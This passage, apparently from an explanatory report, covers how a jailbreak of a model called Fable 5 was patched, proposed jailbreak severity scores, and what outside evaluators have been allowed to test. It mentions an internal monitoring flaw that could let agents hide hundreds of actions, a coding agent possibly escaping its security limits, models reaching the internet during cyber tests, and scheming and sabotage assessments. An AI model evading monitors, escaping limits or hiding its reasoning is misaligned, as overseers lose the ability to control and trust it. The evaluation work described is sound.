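A week into the suspension, thezvi argued that Anthropic couldn't fix this bypass, because a model that writes secure code has to recognise insecure code, and anyone who sees its corrections can work out what was wrong. The only options he saw were to stop blocking requests to find flaws or to take away much of Fable's ability to code.

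He also thought that Fable's wide safety margin had helped create the problem. When someone finds a way to get an answer to a request inside the margin, the safeguard appears to have failed, even if the answer is harmless. A wider margin will produce more of these apparent failures.

The repair shows that his first argument was too strong. Anthropic blocked the reported technique without removing Fable's coding ability, and the government accepted the result. Officials had told WIRED that Anthropic would have to make sure nobody could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic never met that demand, and said on 30 June that people would find more jailbreaks.

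But thezvi was right that the skill of fixing flaws is hard to separate from the skill of exploiting them. Anthropic concedes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch, so a model that fixes an unknown flaw also reveals it. The new classifier learned to recognise one way of asking and didn't separate the two skills. The extra interruptions to ordinary programming are what one would expect from his argument, although they seem to have been much milder than he feared.

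Anthropic's list of what to block classes secure coding, debugging and the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign, so blocking any of these is a mistake. The classifiers should stop Fable from writing exploits and from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. This makes more sense than trying to separate attack from defence, because an attacker gains little when Fable finds a flaw that those models could easily have found.

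The rule is still hard to apply because the classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find, and that difficulty changes whenever a better model comes out. The rule also blocks help with the most obscure flaws, which defenders are least likely to find by themselves.

Anthropic's September decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities is close to the first of thezvi's two options. The July classifier got the model back into service, but Anthropic had to change its policy to resolve much of the conflict he had described.

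### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Part of the dispute arose because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a framework that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

The score has four parts. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of different attack tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a real attack, and discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

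In Anthropic's fuller draft, the sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

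Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Frontier Model Forum published a later version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware, which published the article, couldn't confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, helped write it. The forum scores each part from 0 to 3. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

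The table scores a hypothetical jailbreak on the forum's scale. A tester with special access spends heavily on computing and finds a prompt that makes a model with safeguards search for one type of web server flaw as well as it could without them. The tester reports the prompt only to the developer.

| Part | What 0 means | What 3 means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | As capable as the model without safeguards | 3 |
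| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of attack | 1, for one type of flaw in many programs |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can automate an attack | 2, for some steering but no expertise |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

The scores add up to 6 out of 12. If someone posts the prompt online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9. If an ordinary public model can later find the same flaws, the capability gain falls to 0. The forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so the jailbreak would then get a very low rating, even if the prompt still worked perfectly.

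By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass also provided no capability gain, so it would rate CJS-0 despite being simple to use and widely known. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic wrote the rules after the event and supplied the test results. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a framework will lack credibility if the companies being judged run it, and that an independent standards body would be better. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't solve this problem, because its members are AI developers.

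Resilient Cyber also warns against using any single score to set priorities. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does, and the US government has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A jailbreak is similarly much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CNAS proposes a rival score that partly reflects this context by including whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself.

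### A repair procedure

The developer should first judge how severe the jailbreak is, which it can do only if it learns of the jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne and said it was creating a team to monitor important channels around the clock. After receiving a report, the developer should reproduce the attack, try reworded versions, and give the same tasks to weaker public models. It should also try the technique on harder tasks than those in the report, since the first demonstration may not show everything the technique can do.

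How a developer patches a jailbreak should depend on its severity. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A crude block is reasonable in an emergency. For a minor jailbreak, the developer can leave the model running while it trains a more precise classifier. In either case, the developer should keep some versions of the attack out of the training data and use them to test the patch. It should also rerun older attacks, because a retrained classifier may miss some that it used to catch.

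Next, the developer should rerun its tests on harmless requests. Software engineers call this regression testing, which means checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For a classifier, the developer can do this with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests.

Suppose the old classifier flags 200 of 100,000 harmless coding requests and the new one flags 500, adding 320 flags and removing 20. The flag rate rises by 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.34. Human reviewers need to read only the 340 requests on which the classifiers disagree to check that these requests are harmless. The developer should also break the results down by user group and by session.

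The developer should then publish how many more attacks the patch stops and how many more harmless requests it flags. Anthropic published only the first number. Giving the second number as a percentage wouldn't help attackers much, and customers could use it to decide whether to move their coding work to another model.

When it introduces the patch, the developer should set a date for narrowing the block. Anthropic promised to keep refining the July classifier but gave no deadline. The block shouldn't lapse automatically, because the danger may remain. By that date, the developer should either narrow the block or publish its evidence for keeping it, along with the latest false-positive rate and a new date.

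## What independent reviewers have tested and been allowed to see

Most of the evidence about Fable 5's repair came from Anthropic, and the public also learned of the US government's favorable opinion of the new safeguards from Anthropic. Outside reviewers could check such claims, but "independently tested" can mean several things. A reviewer may have tested whether the safeguards stop harm, usually by trying to jailbreak them; whether the model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developer intends, including when nobody seems to be watching; or whether the safeguards degrade the model's quality or safety.

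A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A classifier that blocked every request would stop all misuse but make the product useless. A well-aligned model may still help a criminal whose request looks innocent.

### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested whether safeguards stop harm, including the original and repaired safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the partners can test both before a broad release. Anthropic also promised computing power, help from its technical staff, and access to the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak.

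These promises cover how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards hold, but not how much harmless work the safeguards block. CAISI could have measured that in June, when it had both versions of Fable's safeguards, by sending the same few thousand ordinary coding requests through each. This would have given the false-positive figure that Anthropic left out. CAISI may have run such a test privately, since officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

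The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also attacked safeguards directly. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes AISI's tests of the safeguards against biological misuse on OpenAI's Agent and GPT-5. AISI worked in weekly rounds from May 2025, with tools the public didn't have. Repeated rounds let the reviewer attack each fix as well as the original fault.

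Independent tests help less if the reviewer can't test the version that customers will get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI couldn't properly verify "the effectiveness of the final configuration". OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. OpenAI's campaigns are some evidence that the safeguards worked, but blocking those jailbreaks doesn't show that a new attack by AISI would have failed.

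### Tests with the safeguards off

In 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5 with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, which is the right way to learn what a model can do. The results show roughly what someone who stole the weights could do, or a vetted user for whom the developer had lifted the safeguards. Ordinary customers and most attackers use the deployed configuration, which these tests didn't cover.

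Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without classifiers completes a simulated attack in 30% of runs. If the classifiers would stop 95% of those successes, a customer who tried the same attack would succeed 1.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.05). If they would stop only half, the customer would succeed 15% of the time. A test with the classifiers off measures the 30% but not the share the classifiers would stop. That share can depend on details such as timing. Fable 5's safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt on ExploitBench, so an attack that needs only 20 turns might often get through.

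Such a test also can't show how the classifiers affect honest users, because it includes neither the classifiers nor honest users. At most, it provides the baseline for a comparison that someone still has to run.

Testing with weaker safeguards is also risky. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations. One involved an AISI cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. OpenAI stressed that the models were running with reduced safeguards that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". That's a fair point, and for the same reason a developer can't cite good results from such a test as evidence about the product it sells.

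METR had nearly everything it needed to test for degradation. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails, along with the model's raw written reasoning. Running the same ordinary tasks on both versions could have shown how much, if at all, the guardrails degraded performance. METR instead set out to measure capability, specifically the length of software tasks the model could complete.

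Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol's alignment by examining it for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in recent OpenAI models and earlier pre-release versions. Because the test compared different models, the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was harder to monitor than other Anthropic models has the same limitation. But that finding concerns the weights, so it should also apply to Fable 5 whenever Fable itself produces the answer.

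### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access to a developer's internal models, data or staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates what this access allows, although it concerns the pace of Anthropic's research and not its safeguards.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't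 have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

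METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The public wording is consistent with that number, but many readers would have imagined a much lower one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

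The same could easily happen with safeguards. For example, only someone with the internal data could say how often Fable 5 fell back for biologists.

Interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for individuals doesn't imply an equal speedup for the company. Staff also told METR that research was advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work by models. An outsider who saw only the poll results might have greatly overestimated the model's effect.

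Even with this much access, the result remained uncertain. Different reasonable choices in the analysis gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wrote that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

METR has used its access to challenge Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automated AI research in its February risk report. METR thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was less critical of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic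 risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR's work on research speed began well before the company promised to bring in embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also has arrangements with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

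### OpenAI's pilot and its four agreements

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI tried a form of embedded evaluation in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, might be able to get around its security limits and do anything its user was allowed to do.

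This test of whether safeguards stop harm was productive. Someone who could only send prompts from outside would have had little chance of finding a gap in an internal monitor. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can talk to researchers and use model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

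| Assessor | Agreed scope | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Alignment, and whether safeguards stop harm |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Alignment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Whether OpenAI measures alignment well |
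| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour | Alignment |

Apollo has the most detailed plan, with six people working within OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims they will assess: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

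Some of Apollo's work comes close to testing whether a safeguard damages safety. Apollo will have access to selected checkpoints and records of what OpenAI changed during training. If OpenAI's safety training had taught a model to hide its reasoning, comparing checkpoints from before and after might reveal the change. But the announced claims don't require Apollo to separate the effect of one safeguard from the rest, so its work could be useful without establishing whether a particular safeguard damages safety.

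METR will examine a single run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

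Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks. It will examine the tests themselves, which matters because a model can pass a poor alignment test without being aligned. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that is different from telling the public whether the models are safe.

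### The promise of "employee-like access"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She added that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", so assessors can't see what employees tell one another there (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

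Apollo's access to staff is also restricted. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about a safeguard may not want to raise it that way, especially since OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the company ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

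One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. As former employees, they may judge OpenAI harshly, but they also saw the process from inside.

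OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with the assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

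OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. How much the restrictions matter depends on the question. To find out how often a model misbehaves, an assessor needs checkpoints and computing power much more than a company's chat logs. But the logs could be the best evidence of whether staff ignore alarms or switch off a monitor that slows them down. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

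Too little time can limit a review as much as restricted access can. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

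WPXI reported that Dario Amodei used the same phrase on 30 November, when he proposed legislation that would put evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. The phrase is imprecise until somebody specifies which employee, because a junior engineer and the head of security can see very different things.

### Payment, publication and the choice of question

METR says it accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates and relies on donations. It does accept access to their models and free tokens for using them. At Anthropic, it used most of the tokens for data analysis. In its 2025 testing programme, OpenAI paid assessors or gave them computing resources regardless of their results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised the policy.

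A reviewer that refuses money still isn't fully independent, because a developer can decline to invite a critic back. METR's experience with Anthropic is mildly reassuring, since METR criticised the company's risk report in May and began its most extensive work there in August. Goodfire's commercial connection to OpenAI is more concerning. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols for the four agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help if the assessors publish what they disclose.

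Publication rules have varied widely between reviews. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether it had done so.

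METR had better terms at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the removed information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

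Although that is a good reason to hide research methods, it doesn't do much to justify hiding how much safeguards reduce a model's quality. Knowing that a classifier blocks 2% of harmless chemistry questions wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

Apollo's terms go further in one respect. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, but the relevant logs are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this weakens Apollo's conclusions.

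According to thezvi, Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public. An assessor may therefore have found problems even if it has published none.

The developer's most important power may be choosing what reviewers examine. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. An honest assessor can answer every agreed question correctly and still miss a more serious problem in a model outside the agreement. It helps that METR could set priorities within its chosen run, but OpenAI still limited it to that run.

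*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas that OpenAI said in September it wants assessors to examine. One is the quality of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check the evidence, whether teams followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Another is whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop models from giving attackers extra help in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, which is sensible for a working jailbreak but less necessary for a high false-positive rate.

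Some evaluators have proposed more general standards. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for looking inside models when testing for threats such as deception, because tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs are more useful as a preliminary check. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance for frontier audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Labelling reviews by level could keep people from mistaking a six-week review of selected tests for a full audit.

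Reviewers sometimes need confidentiality too, since a developer that knows the prompts can tune its safeguards to pass the test. MINT Research describes an arrangement in which Google can't see an evaluator's prompts. This is especially useful for a government body whose questions about weapons are themselves sensitive.

### Who has tested for degradation

Reviewers with special access mostly studied other questions, and none of the government tests or embedded assessments described above set out to measure how much safeguards degrade a frontier model. The closest outside evidence comes from groups with ordinary product access, such as Latch and Vals AI, which couldn't run the same models without their safeguards.

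That choice is understandable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to check claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations". METR's team at Anthropic had about 28 person-weeks, and missing a catastrophic risk would matter far more than safeguards that frustrate a few thousand chemists. Developers also have a commercial reason to notice lost quality, because customers complain and leave.

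Customers are much less likely to notice that a safeguard has made a model harder to monitor, or that a fallback model is easier to hijack. Outside review matters more for these losses, which ordinary access is also least able to reveal. Apollo's planned report on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability could provide some of the missing evidence, if OpenAI's redactions leave enough for readers to judge.

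## How a reviewer can check a claim of no degradation

No outside review has yet set out to measure how much safeguards degrade a frontier model, so the procedure below is untried as a whole. Reviewers have carried out most of its parts separately. A reviewer who lacks the access for one step can usually still reach some conclusion.

| Step | Access needed | What a reviewer can conclude without it |
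|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the version | The developer's written statement of what it compared, and when | Whether the reviewer's own reading of the public claim holds on the day of the test |
| 2. Get both configurations | The same weights with and without the added layer | How often the product blocks or diverts requests, but not how much worse its answers are |
| 3. Draw two samples | Random real requests, and more from heavily affected groups | Results on public or donated requests, but no rate for all users |
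| 4. Label the flagged cases | The flagged requests and the rules behind the classifier | Only that mistaken blocks are no more common than all blocks |
| 5. Rerun quality and safety tests | Both configurations, computing power, and records of the model's reasoning and actions | How good and how safe the product is, but not whether the safeguards made it so |
| 6. Inspect the logs | Records of every change to the model and its safeguards | Whether the product's behaviour changed between two dates, but not why |
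| 7. Publish the result and its limits | The right to publish unfavourable findings and to describe redactions | Nothing that readers can check for themselves |

### Fixing the claim and the versions

The reviewer should ask the developer to state the claim in writing, including the baseline, the products, the users and the largest acceptable loss. Some published claims are about something else. For example, the 85% fall in biology fallbacks compares two versions of Fable 5 that both had classifiers, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding them. The reviewer should also publish the test plan before seeing any results, so that neither side can change the acceptable loss afterwards.

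The reviewer then needs proof that the version under test is the one customers will get, which AISI lacked for GPT-5.5's safeguards. The developer can easily provide it with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. The developer hashes the weights, classifiers, system prompts and routing rules on the day of the test and again at release, while the reviewer watches. Matching codes show that the files are the same without revealing what is in them. The list of files has to be complete, though, because a steering vector stored in an unlisted file wouldn't change any of the codes.

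A reviewer can check a blocking classifier with fairly narrow access. To measure false positives, the reviewer mainly needs stored requests and the classifier's decisions on them. The unguarded model's answers then show how much users lost when the classifier diverted them. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access as an employee working on similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. That broader access is sensible for finding out whether training has taught a model to deceive.

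### Sampling and labelling real requests

A random sample of traffic will include few requests from some of the most affected groups. If biologists send one request in 1,000, a random sample of 100,000 will contain only about 100 of theirs. The reviewer should therefore draw a separate sample of several thousand biology requests and report its results on their own.

Traffic from a product with safeguards can also understate the damage, because people stop sending the kinds of requests that keep getting diverted. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 questions a week, of which the classifier would divert 600, and it takes 500 of those 600 to another product. The classifier then diverts 100 of the remaining 500 requests, or 20%, although the safeguard affected 60% of the laboratory's work. The reviewer can avoid this by using requests from before the safeguard existed, or by asking laboratories which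 tasks they would like to use the model for. Users who volunteer their requests are probably more frustrated than most, so those requests are better for comparing two versions than for estimating how common blocks are.

Experts from outside the company should then judge a random sample of the flagged requests. A few hundred are enough for a useful estimate. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests, and experts find that 360 of 400 randomly chosen flags were harmless, about 90% of flags are mistakes, give or take 3 percentage points. Mistaken blocks then make up about 0.045% of traffic. The experts should see flagged and unflagged requests mixed together and unlabeled, since knowing the classifier's output could easily influence their judgment. Two experts, such as virologists, should label each request independently. If they often disagree, the boundary between harmful and harmless requests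 is probably unclear.

It helps to ask the experts separately whether the request broke the developer's written rules and whether answering it would have been dangerous. If most flagged requests broke the rules but few were dangerous, the classifier is accurate and the policy is too broad, which retraining the classifier wouldn't fix.

Labelling ordinary traffic reveals much less about the harmful requests that a classifier misses, so measuring those misses takes deliberate attacks. Suppose the experts read 2,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful. The true rate of harmful requests in unflagged traffic could still be about 0.15%. In 10 million requests, that would be roughly 15,000 misses, three times the 5,000 requests that the classifier flags.

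### Tests, logs and publication

The quality and safety tests should include some that the developer hasn't seen, and enough tasks to rule out a loss of the agreed size. There is a precedent for outside testing in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has a good motive to look for faults. A review of degradation would also have to test each model with and without its safeguards.

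Next, the reviewer compares the developer's internal record of changes with what the developer told users. The record should cover classifier thresholds, system prompts, steering vectors and routing rules as well as the weights. Such logs can be huge, so reviewers may want to use AI agents to read them, but people should still read a random sample of the log and every entry that supports a finding. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

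A reviewer without the logs can send the same 1,000 borderline but harmless requests every day. If the share that the product flags jumps from 10% to 15% overnight, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. This test wouldn't detect a safeguard that silently weakens answers, like the one Anthropic used in June, unless the reviewer also grades the answers. The requests should come from ordinary-looking accounts, because a developer can treat known testers differently.

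The published result should give the loss and its margin of error for each group, the date, and any questions the reviewer couldn't answer. A fair conclusion might be that the loss was under 1 point for programmers, but that the test was too small to tell whether the same was true for chemists. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a useful template because it requires auditors of AI developers to describe their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and requires the lead auditor to sign the report.

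### A scale of evidence

The following scale is this reference's own and not an established standard. It grades the evidence that the public can see.

1. **Stated by the developer.** The developer gives a result without enough detail for anyone to judge how it was obtained.
2. **Published with method.** The developer also describes the data, the measure and the comparison well enough for others to criticise them.
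3. **Reproduced by outsiders.** Someone independent gets a similar result from their own test.
4. **Audited with internal access.** An independent reviewer checks the developer's records and both configurations, and publishes an account of the work.

A claim at a higher level can still be false. A large outside test of the public product can show more about what customers get than an audit with most of its evidence redacted.

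The claim of a 0.05% refusal rate for Anthropic's weapons classifiers is at level 2. Cunningham and colleagues name the model and the dates, describe the classifier, and define the rate as the share of queries refused. Their account of the trial doesn't give the number of queries, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but those attacks didn't measure its refusal rate. Outsiders can't reproduce the figure because only Anthropic has the traffic behind it, so the claim would have to skip level 3 and get an audit to go higher. An audit should be fairly easy, since a reviewer could rerun the classifier on a stored sample of queries.

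The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is at level 1. Anthropic explained how it retrained the classifier but said only that the measurement came from "our testing" across its products. An outsider can test the current classifier but can no longer run the June version. Anyone who saved June results for a fixed set of biology questions could ask those questions again, although later changes to the model and its safeguards would complicate the comparison. To let outsiders check an improvement, a developer should keep the old classifier and let a reviewer run both versions.

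The description of Fable 5's safeguards as "extraordinarily strong" is also at level 1. CAISI's researchers did test the safeguards, but the words are Anthropic's summary of what the researchers thought, given without a method or any figures. CAISI's private work might deserve level 4 if it were public. A narrower claim, that skilled attackers failed to find a universal jailbreak within a limited test, reaches level 3 because of FAR.AI's work in July. Neither claim is evidence that the safeguards caused little degradation.

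### Obstacles and possible answers

Users' privacy is a serious obstacle to sampling real traffic, because people write to chatbots about their illnesses, their clients and their unreleased products. The Illinois act lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. The stated purpose is to protect trade secrets and security, but the same rules would suit private conversations. The reviewer could choose the sample, the developer could remove names, and the experts could read the rest on site. Removing names isn't always enough, since a rare disease and a small town may identify a patient. For the most sensitive customers, the reviewer can ask for consent or use public conversations, though the result may not represent those customers.

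Developers have good reason to keep classifier thresholds secret, because attackers could use them. A reviewer can avoid most of this problem by publishing how many harmless requests the safeguards block in each broad subject, without the threshold or the exact wording of the requests. If a developer insists on removing anything else, the reviewer should be able to explain how much the removal matters. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it this right, and its reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

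A slow review may also be out of date by the time it is finished. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69, and it revised Fable 5's classifiers twice before replacing it, so a three-month review could describe a product that is no longer available. Collecting and labelling the requests takes the most time, but the reviewer can do this once and reuse the set. When a new version arrives, the reviewer reruns the stored requests, and experts read only the answers that have changed and any new kinds of request. The reviewer should keep part of the set secret and replace some of it each time, because the developer may otherwise tune its classifiers to pass.

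The question of who pays the reviewer is harder to solve. In September, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company to do work that includes testing its safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now because Anthropic considers it urgent. On the same day, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they evaluate or accept payment that depends on their findings.

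Accenture appears to fail the first of those conditions. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A firm that sells Claude-based services has a reason not to publish results that make Claude look bad. Accenture does know how businesses use AI, though, which should help it notice when safeguards get in the way of ordinary work.

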